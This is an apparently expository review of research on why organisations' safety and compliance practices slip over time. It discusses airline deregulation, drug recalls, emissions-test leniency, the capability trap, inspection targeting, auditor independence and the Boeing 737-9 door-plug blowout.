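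However, Raghavan and Rhoades, who had more years of data, reported that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Rose had earlier noted that rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the trend, but four years were too few to interpret. The claim that accident rates did not rise is therefore best supported for the first decade after 1978.

The evidence on the safety of airlines that entered the market after deregulation is mixed. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was about 1 in 870,000 per flight on the new jet carriers and 1 in 11.8 million on the established ones. The risk on the new carriers was nearly 14 times as high, but that figure rests on only three fatal crashes, each at a different one of the 19 new airlines. Studies that counted all accidents found that the new airlines did no worse than the established ones, and in one study their accident rate was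 less than half as high.

This record refutes the prediction that price competition would make flying more dangerous than it had been, but not the weaker claim that flying would have become even safer without competition. For example, if accidents would have fallen by 60% under the old rules, instead of 54%, there would have been 40 accidents for every 100 before, rather than 46. Competition would then have caused 15% more accidents, even though the total fell. Accident rates vary too much from year to year for a comparison with the trend to rule out an effect of that size.

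The government also deregulated only the business side of the industry. The FAA kept setting and enforcing safety standards, so the episode shows what happened when competition increased under a working regulator. Deregulation is a better measure of competition than an airline's profits are, but industry averages can't show whether any particular airline's safety practices weakened after the FAA certified it.

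Competition may even have saved lives on balance, because cheaper flights drew people away from driving, which is far more dangerous. One estimate was that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought this implausibly high, but calculated that even a fifth of the effect would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of US airline passengers killed in any of the previous ten years.

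### Generic drugs and recalls

Unlike airline passengers, who hear about crashes, patients usually can't tell a well-made generic drug from a badly made one, which removes much of the reward for quality. In *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry*, Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) tested the effect of competition in such a market. They measured competition with the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drugs, which shows which products were approved as generics. A generic company must show that its drug is equivalent to the original but has considerable freedom in how to make it.

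Drug firms whose products faced more competition had more manufacturing recalls, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018), which describes data on 939 recalls at 64 firms between 2002 and 2014. Serious recalls increased. In these cases, the drug could kill or cause medically reversible harm, and managers have little choice about whether to recall it. Recalls for minor problems, such as small labelling mistakes, became less common.

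The researchers suspect that managers under competitive pressure overlook minor problems. Both sorts of recall should have risen if competition simply made manufacturing worse, or fallen if it made companies more careful. But nobody observed the recalls that companies may have avoided, and tough competition might also push firms to fix labelling mistakes, which is cheap, while neglecting costlier problems on the production line.

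Unlike Rose and Madsen, Ball and colleagues measured competition itself. But competition among generics lowers prices, so some of the effect may come from thin profit margins, and a company short of money for other reasons might behave the same way. The FDA had already approved these drugs, but the researchers tested whether recalls were related to the amount of competition, not to the time since approval. They found worse outcomes under more competition, but they didn't show that any plant had once done better.

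Later research makes cost-cutting a more plausible explanation. Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described a study that matched generic drugs with the same active ingredient, form and route of administration. Those made in India had over 50% more serious adverse events than those made in the United States, and the gap was greatest for older drugs, which have lower margins. Ball called this a race to the bottom on cost, which she said is rational because buyers can't check quality. The study compares places of manufacture, not levels of competition. Older drugs may also come from different plants, so the pattern doesn't show that any one plant got worse as prices fell.

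### Inspectors who compete for customers

In some markets, customers can see how strict a company is and prefer a more lenient one. New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions. A driver whose car fails faces a repair bill and may take future tests, along with years of repair business, to another garage. Mechanics can help a dirty car pass by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car in its place.

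*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities. Pass rates rose with each additional competitor near a garage, up to the sixth. Differences between the cars are very unlikely to explain this. The effect was larger for cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain unless mechanics were cheating. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the customer's car, while garages with loyal customers responded less to competition.

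This is the clearest evidence that competition itself can weaken a safeguard. The researchers measured the number of rivals, and because prices were restricted, garages could not simply charge less. Ball, Shah and Wowak note that competition generally improves quality when prices are regulated. Here too it improved quality from the drivers' point of view, because they wanted a pass.

The garages, however, are the inspectors, not the organisations being inspected. They most resemble the private firms that certify factories and audit software companies, so the result is better evidence about how reliable certificates are than about how certified companies behave.

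The pattern over time also differs from decay. New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency, probably because they had few customers and poor odds of survival, so financial pressure may explain some of the effect. A theory that Bennett and colleagues cite predicts that such firms will comply better once they are established. Practice would then be worst soon after the state licensed a garage and improve later.

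Competition may also matter less than how strict the standard is. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on carmakers that cheated in emissions tests. The research found that each 1% tightening of the limits raised the probability of cheating by 1.72%, almost twice the combined effect of competition between individual models and across the market. Carmakers tended to meet the limits on expensive cars, whose margins could cover the cost.

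Drug plants would be a good place to test whether competition speeds up decay after a milestone. When a patent expires, generic rivals enter the market at a time that has little to do with how well the original maker runs its plant. Researchers could compare the FDA's inspections of that plant before and after the rivals enter with inspections of plants whose products gained no new rivals. Secrecy about which plant makes which drug used to prevent this comparison, but Ball's team has now linked many generics to their plants using drug labels, and the same method might work for the original drugs.

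## Other predictors of backsliding

An organisation with no competitors can still let its safety practices slip. Managers can meet an output target by cutting the time staff spend on maintenance and training. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why managers who do this often become convinced that it worked, and calls the result the capability trap.

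### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman start from a simple relationship:

output = hours spent working × capability

Capability here means what an hour of work produces. It grows slowly when people maintain machines, train, and fix the causes of recurring faults, and declines slowly when they don't. A manager who moves an hour from upkeep to production gets the extra output at once, while the loss of capability may not show for months. By then output is short again, so the manager takes more time from upkeep and capability falls faster.

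Suppose a team at the valve factory works 40 hours a week, with 32 spent making valves and 8 on upkeep, such as calibrating the test bench and training newcomers. It makes 10 valves an hour, or 320 a week. With no upkeep, capability would fall by 8% a quarter. Each weekly hour of upkeep prevents one percentage point of that fall, so eight hours keep it steady. Managers then raise the target to 340 valves, and the team takes whatever time it needs from upkeep. (All the figures are invented.)

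| Quarter | Valves per hour | Hours making valves | Hours of upkeep | Valves per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 320 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 340 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 34.7 | 5.3 | 340 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 35.7 | 4.3 | 340 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 37.0 | 3.0 | 340 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 39.0 | 1.0 | 340 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 0 | 325 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 0 | 299 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 40.0 | 0 | 275 |

The team meets its target for five quarters, so a manager who looked only at output would see nothing wrong in that time. By the eighth quarter, the team makes 14% fewer valves than it did at the start. If it then spent 12 hours a week on upkeep, output would at first drop further, to about 192 valves, and capability would take about ten quarters to return to its old level.

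Hours of upkeep fall from the first quarter onward, so they would give a much earlier warning than output does. They are also closer to what a safety auditor wants to know.

Managers can easily misread the early quarters. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, managers press each worker for six more productive hours a week. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and other idle time, and take the other four from training and process improvement. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and conclude that people had been slacking, so they overestimate the real gain in effort by a factor of three. When output later falls, they apply more pressure. Workers also have reason to hide their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone there overstated their progress and hid known defects.

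The theory came from more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. A companion study, *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, followed one firm's attempts to improve two of its core processes. Case studies like these can help work out how a trap might operate, but they can't show how common it is.

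In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. Some plants then adopted a programme of planned maintenance, which staff learned partly through a simulation game. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at those plants and rose by 7% at 23 comparable non-participating plants. The time between pump failures also improved faster at the participating plants. But Du Pont did not assign plants to the programme at random, so those that joined may have had more willing managers.

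At a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months. Pumps later went 58 months between failures instead of 12, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. Lima had no comparison group, and the threat of closure had given its staff another reason to improve.

Neither case involved a compliance milestone, but a remark from Du Pont suggests how one could set off the trap. A team member there predicted that once problems became rarer, the company would move people off the work and the problems would come back. A certificate could encourage the same decision, since managers may take it as a sign that the problem is solved.

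### Which organisations keep their promises

The capability trap predicts backsliding where production pressure is high. Research on promises to regulators and customers has found other warning signs, some of which outsiders can see.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to regulate themselves. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

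The finding about threats seems to conflict with *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005), which found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. Both results can be true because the threats come at different times. Once a regulator accepts a promise made to escape a penalty, the firm may already have what it wanted, but a firm that expects to lose a customer if it breaks its promise has a continuing reason to keep it.

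*Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices* (Bird, Short and Toffel, 2019) examines organisational factors at 3,276 factories in 55 countries. The factories' customers required them to meet a code covering areas such as wages, working hours and safety. One firm carried out more than 8,000 audits of these factories against the same code between 2012 and 2015. This removes some of the measurement differences that affect other studies, though individual auditors could still vary.

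Bird and colleagues used regression analysis to find which factories improved most between audits. Factories that had unions or were certified to management standards such as ISO 9001 improved more. Factories that paid workers by the piece improved less. Unions and certified management systems partly offset the effect of piece-rate pay, and factories with both improved faster.

The result for piece-rate pay fits the capability trap well. A worker paid for each shirt loses money by stopping for a fire drill or using a machine guard that slows the work. Short and Toffel's later article, *Manage the Suppliers That Could Harm Your Brand* (2021), gives similar reasons for the finding. Unions may help because workers can report hazards through them, and certified systems require internal audits, which might catch lapses before an outside auditor does.

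The result for certificates is more surprising, since Aravind and Christmann found that certified facilities as a whole did not perform significantly better on the environment than uncertified ones. But Bird and colleagues measured improvement in labour practices, not the level of environmental performance. A certificate may be a poor indicator of how good a factory is today but still a sign that its managers are used to correcting problems. Factories choose whether to seek certification, however, so requiring it of all of them might not produce the same improvement. Bird and colleagues' study is also only indirect evidence about backsliding, because a factory that improves slowly is not necessarily getting worse.

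Suppliers also seem to improve more under outside scrutiny. Short and Toffel's 2021 article reports more improvement in countries with more non-governmental organisations per person and a freer press, which both make it more likely that someone will expose bad conditions. Suppliers to brands that had already suffered bad publicity over labour practices also improved more. The article also describes Matthew Amengual and Greg Distelhorst's study of suppliers to the clothing company Gap, in which suppliers that failed an audit improved only after Gap formally linked its future orders to their labour standards.

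### Choosing workplaces by predicted injuries

OSHA can visit very few of the roughly 8 million American workplaces it covers, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), so regulators have a practical reason to want a forecast of backsliding.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) tested whether OSHA could have made better choices about which workplaces to inspect. They used an OSHA programme that focused on workplaces with high past injury rates but assigned some inspections at random. On average, an inspected workplace had about 24 serious injuries over the next five years, 2.4 (9%) fewer than it would have had without the inspection.

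Because some inspections were assigned at random, the researchers could also estimate where inspections did the most good. They used machine learning, which searches data for combinations of characteristics that predict an outcome, to produce two alternative rules for assigning inspectors. One sends them where they would prevent the most injuries, and the other where the most injuries would occur without an inspection.

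These rules can favour different workplaces. Suppose 40 serious injuries are expected at a foundry and 20 at a warehouse, and an inspection would prevent 5% of the foundry's injuries or 20% of the warehouse's. The foundry has more expected injuries, but inspecting it would prevent two, while inspecting the warehouse would prevent four.

OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries if it had inspected the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. This second method is more practical for other regulators because they can predict injuries from ordinary records, whereas estimating how many injuries an inspection would prevent generally requires something like OSHA's random assignment.

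The estimates describe what OSHA could have achieved in the past, and the doubling is a best case. They also depend on injury records, which employers may not keep honestly. According to an account of related research published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, targeting by injury rate alone sends OSHA to many firms that fully comply and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. The researchers suspected that financial turmoil and violations of other regulations would be better warning signs, but this was still a hypothesis at that stage.

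Predicting injuries is also different from predicting backsliding. An injury forecast will rank a sawmill that has ten injuries every year as a higher risk than an office supplier whose injuries have risen from two to six, though only the supplier has got worse. To predict backsliding, researchers would have to train a model on changes in practice after a milestone, but most organisations don't measure practice often enough to provide the data.

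Even a good model would often be wrong about individual organisations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 certified factories will slip badly next year, and a model flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 80 factories that will slip and 180 that won't, so only 31% of its warnings are correct. But an inspector who visits 100 flagged factories would reach about 31 that will slip, compared with about 10 if the factories were chosen at random. Such forecasts are therefore useful for deciding which factories to inspect, but they are weak grounds for punishing a factory.

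### The FDA's scoring model

The FDA has used past violations and time since the last inspection in this way for years. Its *Risk-Based Method for Prioritizing CGMP Inspections of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Sites* (2004) explained that the agency needed to do so because it could no longer meet its legal two-year deadline for inspections. Over 25 years, the number of registered drug establishments had risen by more than 400% while inspections had fallen by more than 60%, so inspections per establishment had dropped by over 92%.

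FDA staff listed more than 70 possible risk factors and then dropped many for lack of usable data. They sorted the rest into three groups:

- **Product:** how much harm a defective drug could do, and how often the FDA has seen recalls of similar products.
- **Process:** how easily production could become contaminated or go out of control, based on a survey of the agency's experts.
- **Facility:** past violations, time since the last inspection, production volume and type of site.

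Each factor has a weight, and by default the model adds up the estimated risks from the three groups to score the site. The FDA planned to use the scores to choose about half of its routine inspections and let its district offices choose the rest.

The FDA gave more weight to plants that had never been inspected, or had gone two years without an inspection, than to plants inspected recently. It keeps the real weights secret, so the points in this example are invented. Suppose two plants make the same drug in the same way. One has a history of violations (3 points) and was inspected last year (1 point). The other has a clean record (1 point) but has not been inspected for three years (3 points). Both would score 4. The agency would want to visit the first because it knows of past problems, and the second because it no longer knows much about the plant.

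A two-year cutoff is cruder than the drug-plant study's logarithmic model. The FDA's criteria now include whether the agency has inspected a site in the last four years, along with recalls and visits by foreign regulators.

The time factor also compensates for weaknesses in using past violations. The FDA expected to reward well-run plants with fewer or less intensive inspections, but if inspections halt decay, as the drug-plant study suggests, this removes a safeguard from those plants. Violation records are also more complete for plants that inspectors visit often, so a model based only on those records would keep sending inspectors back to the same plants. Raising a plant's score after a long time without an inspection eventually sends inspectors to the others too.

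The score ranks plants by danger to patients, so a perfectly run maker of sterile injections may rank above a careless maker of skin cream. Outsiders can't check how well the model predicts which plants will fail, because the weights and individual scores are secret.

### How the predictors compare

Some predictors of a worse inspection report reflect how closely people look for problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) found in nearly 17,000 audits that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. Managers can also use their discretion in ways that hide problems. For example, drug companies facing more competition made fewer of the minor recalls that are left to managers' discretion.

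| Predictor | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time since inspection | Longer gaps go with worse results | Moderate: large FDA datasets, but the link weakened in one when plants were their own comparison |
| Merger | Worse practice afterwards | Limited: one study of drug plants, though mergers have clear dates |
| Past violations | Less follow-through on commitments | Moderate: may reflect lasting poor practice more than decline |
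| Outside scrutiny | More follow-through and improvement | Moderate: studies in several settings agree, but most are observational |
| Finances | Lower profits usually go with more accidents | Moderate: mainly airlines, and one study found most risk near the profit target |
| Inspector familiarity | Fewer violations reported | Strong for detection, but says little about actual practice |
| Managerial discretion | Fewer minor problems disclosed under competition | Weak: one study of drug recalls, with the hidden problems inferred |

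## What inspections and surveillance audits achieve

A forecast of backsliding is useful only if someone can act on it, usually by sending an inspector or auditor. The visit can detect lapses, deter them or get them repaired. If the valve factory's auditor notices that workers are testing valves for twenty-five seconds instead of sixty, the audit has detected a lapse, but it has repaired the lapse only if the factory goes back to sixty seconds and stays there. If workers at another factory never shorten the test because they expect an auditor to catch them, the audit has deterred them, and the auditor will find nothing to report.

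### Injuries after a random inspection

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. All were single-site firms. The researchers matched each chosen firm with one from the same industry and region, taking the closest in size when there were several candidates.

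The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the injury logs that OSHA requires. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order better record-keeping, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) noted, for example, that very large manufacturing plants more than doubled their reported injury rates in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

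Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison firms. The average injury therefore cost about 18% less, so inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

They found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, and inspections had no detectable effect on jobs or pay. This matters for competition because a firm that became safer but lost business would have a reason to let safety slip again. But the estimate for sales was too imprecise to show whether inspected firms lost business, since it was consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

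A Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its random sample, so they chose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors may have had some of those firms on their list and skipped them, perhaps for reasons related to safety.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied a federal programme that did not have this problem, because they knew which workplaces had been in OSHA's random draw. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, describes an analysis of 13,251 workplaces. Those that OSHA chose had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over the year of the inspection and the next three, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

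The effect of being inspected was probably larger than 3%, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it chose and, within three years, also inspected 24% of those it had not chosen. Dividing 3% by the difference of about 56 percentage points gives an effect of about 5%. Johnson and colleagues published an estimate of 9%, but they used a different method and covered five years. An inspection seems to make a dangerous workplace modestly safer for several years, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

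Neither study isolates deterrence. Injuries could fall after an inspection because managers fix the violations, learn from the inspector, pay more attention to safety or fear another visit. Their comparisons also leave out any deterrence at uninspected workplaces. If the threat of inspection made every dangerous workplace in California 5% safer, the comparison firms would benefit as much as the inspected ones, and the difference between them would not change.

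Inspections pose little financial threat to most employers. If an employer has a 1% chance of being inspected in a given year, and the inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a violation that carries a $10,000 fine, the expected fine is $50 a year. (The 50% and $10,000 are invented.) A certified company is much more likely to be caught because it faces a surveillance audit nearly every year, but a private certifier can't fine it and would lose a customer by withdrawing the certificate.

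The kind of repair may partly explain why the effect lasted in California despite the evidence of decay in drug plants. A guard fitted to a machine protects workers for years, but people have to keep disinfecting their gloves. The inspected firms could also have slipped somewhat after the visit and still had fewer injuries than the comparison firms, much as the Abu Dhabi hospital stayed well above its starting point.

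### When the same investigator returns

An inspection's result is useful to patients or customers only if it helps predict the quality of products made later. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether it does, using seven years of data on American medical devices. They linked 4,767 FDA inspections to 2,863 later recalls and used a statistical model to estimate each plant's recall hazard, roughly its chance of a recall at a given time.

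Inspection results reliably predicted recalls when the investigator had not been to the plant before, but became less reliable with each return visit by the same person. Whatever the investigator concluded, the recall hazard was also 21% higher after their second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Third visits were uncommon, so the 57% figure is based on only 171 inspections.

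Siemsen, quoted in INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), suggested that managers and a returning investigator get used to each other, which allows the plant to relax its standards. On this explanation, the visit would deter less. The investigator may also notice less, as Jin and Lee found with restaurant inspectors in Florida.

The online appendix to the device study gives some evidence that the FDA did not cause the pattern by sending the same investigators back to troubled plants. A plant's previous inspection result and recent recalls did not predict how often its next investigator had been there before.

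The appendix also separates repeat visits by whether the investigator had done the plant's previous inspection. This was true of 1,147 of the 1,570 repeat visits, and these consecutive visits were associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard was about 40% lower. The risk therefore seems to come from an unbroken relationship between one investigator and one plant rather than from knowing the plant, which may even help.

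Investigators were about as likely to find grounds for official action on a repeat visit as on a first one. If plants were getting worse, as the extra recalls suggest, investigators should have found such grounds more often, so they may have been catching a smaller share of the problems. This is uncertain because the estimate is imprecise and is also consistent with a moderate increase in official action.

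Ball, Siemsen and Shah proposed two remedies. Under rotation, an investigator would never inspect the same plant twice. Under sequencing, an investigator could return, but not for two inspections in a row. They estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20%, and add $800,000 to the FDA's annual travel costs. That is $8,000 per recall prevented, which is cheap if the estimate is right. But the estimate assumes that repeat visits cause the extra recalls, and nobody has tested this by assigning investigators at random. Sequencing seems better based on the evidence in the appendix, since it keeps the investigators who return after a break.

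### Who chooses and pays the auditor

FDA investigators work for the government, but certifiers and many other auditors are hired by the companies they audit. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* found that garages that competed for drivers passed more cars. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their auditors.

Highly polluting plants in Gujarat have to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm can lose its licence for inaccurate reports and can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. At most plants, taking all the measurements cost more than that, so auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

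Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
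- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. The same auditors reported more honestly at plants under the new rules than at their other plants, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

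Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change by the usual convention. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for readings far above the limit. This is better evidence of deterrence than the California study provides, because the plants cut pollution after better detection made the threat of punishment more credible.

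The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, but they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Rotation alone was not enough, since the old rules already limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant. The final pollution survey was about six months after the last audit visit, too soon to show whether plants would stay cleaner for years.

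Companies choose and pay the certifiers that carry out their surveillance audits, just as they chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old system. The rate of false reports may be quite different for surveillance audits, because auditing a management system takes more judgement than measuring pollution, and accreditation bodies check some of the certifiers' work. But honest certificates might also achieve less than honest pollution reports did, because many certified companies have no regulator to act on the findings.

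### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a nearly new Boeing 737-9, six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place had been missing since the plane left the factory.

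Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the door plug on 18 September 2023 so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted staff to refit the bolts and an inspector to check them, but nobody did. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, and other workers covered it with insulation and wall panels. The door team member with the most experience of opening plugs was on leave.

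Boeing and the FAA had known for years that workers were not following the instruction on removing parts:

| Date | What Boeing or the FAA found or did |
|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | Boeing substantially revised the instruction 11 times after reviews, audits and FAA findings |
| 2018–2023 | The instruction came up in 16 compliance issues, 9 disclosed by Boeing and 7 raised by the FAA |
| 2020–2023 | Boeing sent staff 12 alerts about it |
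| November 2021 | An internal audit of the 737 line found that poor reviews of work instructions had led to an unauthorised removal |
| October 2022 – September 2023 | FAA audits at Renton recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which named the instruction |
| June 2023 | Boeing began a risk assessment of removals, which was unfinished at the time of the accident |
| July 2023 | Boeing reminded all employees when they had to document removals |
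| September 2023 | Workers opened and closed the door plug without a record |

Auditors did not discover that the record for this plug was missing, but they had found the underlying problem many times, so the main failure was in correcting it.

Boeing's fixes made the instruction harder to follow. When workers broke it, the company added a clarification, and by 2023 the instruction was more than 50 pages long, with links to others. More of it covered when a removal record was unnecessary than when workers needed one. The FAA accepted every corrective action that Boeing proposed, so on paper each issue had an approved fix.

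Boeing was also relying on less experienced staff. It had cut 737 production after two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and again during the pandemic, when many older employees left. From 2022 it hired quickly to raise output, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told investigators that the share of its employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30%. Boeing did not assess the risk of this change. The other four door team members whom investigators interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for less than two years, and none had opened a plug.

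The FAA had plenty of findings but no good way to connect them. Eight of the 16 compliance issues came from the 737 line, or little more than one a year over six years. An inspector who looked at only one year's findings would have seen a minor problem and missed that it kept coming back. The FAA normally destroyed these records five years after closing a case.

The planning software that the FAA used to score each factory's risk and decide how many audits to do did not help much either. Boeing's three main factories would always have received the highest rating because of their output, number of models and suppliers, so the score did not help inspectors decide where to look. The NTSB could not tell whether the software took past violations into account. Some FAA inspectors knew that the removal instruction had a history of problems, but none of the 76 audits the FAA completed at Renton in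 the year before the accident recorded a violation of it.

In December 2020, the FAA also accepted Boeing's voluntary safety management system, a company-wide programme for finding and controlling risks. It then did no surveillance of the programme because the law did not require it. After the accident, investigators asked 15 production workers and managers about the programme, and none could explain what it was. Boeing had not planned to finish extending it to the production line until 2025, so the programme was incomplete and this was not necessarily a case of decoupling. Still, the FAA's acceptance was little evidence of what happened on the factory floor.

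Investigators looked closely at the removal instruction only because the plug blew out, so Boeing may have properly fixed many other problems that the FAA found. After the accident, airlines inspected the plugs on nearly all the other 737-9s and found every bolt in place.

### What changed after the blowout

The FAA began requiring Boeing to earn its production speed. It capped output of the 737 MAX, the family that includes the 737-9, at 38 planes a month, according to Michigan Public (2025). It also set out to hire more than 15 inspectors, increased inspectors' presence in the factory and began meeting weekly with Boeing about its progress.

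Boeing revised the removal instruction in June 2024 and changed its software so that only staff with extra training could start a removal. New door workers must now perform each task ten times under supervision. Workers must finish certain jobs before a plane moves to the next position on the line, unless managers assess the risk of moving it with those jobs unfinished. Boeing also redesigned the plug. If the FAA certifies the new design, workers won't be able to fit the wall panels unless extra devices are holding the plug in place. The redesign is a stronger fix than another alert because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to fill in a form.

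These changes did not immediately remove the pressure on staff. In a Boeing survey in May 2024, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). An FAA audit earlier that year had found 23 cases in which employees did not follow processes or lacked the skill to do so.

The NTSB also asked the FAA to change its own system. Its recommendations, listed in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, include keeping records for more than five years, tracking recurring problems, and checking whether the previous year's corrective actions worked before planning the next year's audits. The last recommendation addresses the reason the removal problem persisted. The FAA had already set target dates for improvements, the latest in March 2028, in response to a separate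 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

In June 2025 the production cap was still in force, and the FAA said it would not lift the cap until it was confident that Boeing could maintain safety and quality (CBS News, *"Multiple system failures" led to door plug flying off Alaska Airlines flight*). Boeing has since tested a rate of 47 planes a month, and its chief executive was cautious about going to 52 (CAPA, *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month*).

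The FAA then gave Boeing back some of its authority to certify its own planes. On 17 July 2026 it announced that Boeing could issue airworthiness certificates, which clear individual planes to fly, for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The decision followed an eight-month review of Boeing's production and quality systems, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). In November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new 737 line and speed up production, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

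The July decision is a new compliance milestone, and it came as Boeing was raising output again. By the FAA's timetable, it may not finish improving its oversight until almost two years after the decision. The best early sign of whether Boeing's safety improvements are lasting would be how many parts workers remove without a record as production rises.

### Whether strict findings disrupt supply

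Regulators may hesitate to demand repairs if they fear that a factory will stop producing something people need. This fear is strongest for medicines. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office found that drug shortages tended to follow when the FDA gave a plant its worst inspection result, "official action indicated". A plausible explanation is that plants fell behind on production while they fixed the problems.

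A badly run plant is more likely both to fail an inspection and to run out of medicine, so failed inspections and shortages could be correlated even if inspections never caused a shortage. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (Wang, Ball and colleagues, 2025) uses instrumental variables to try to separate the effect of the inspection result from that of the plant's quality. This method relies on something that influences the result but has no other connection with shortages. An investigator's strictness, for example, could serve, provided the FDA doesn't send its strictest investigators to the worst plants.

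Their analysis reversed the earlier finding. Over the next twelve months, plants with a "voluntary action" result were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage, and those with an "official action" result were 96.4% less likely, according to Gies Business' *Study* (2025). Wang attributes this to plants making their production more reliable when they have to fix quality problems. The larger effect of "official action" fits this explanation, because only that result obliges a plant to respond.

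The direction of this result is more believable than its size. An FDA task force attributed 62% of drug shortages between 2013 and 2017 to quality problems. If inspections had prevented all of those shortages and no others, the total would have fallen by 62%, less than either estimate. Plants with bad results probably have more quality-related shortages than average, but a 96% fall would still mean repairs prevented nearly every shortage, including those caused by rising demand or a lack of ingredients.

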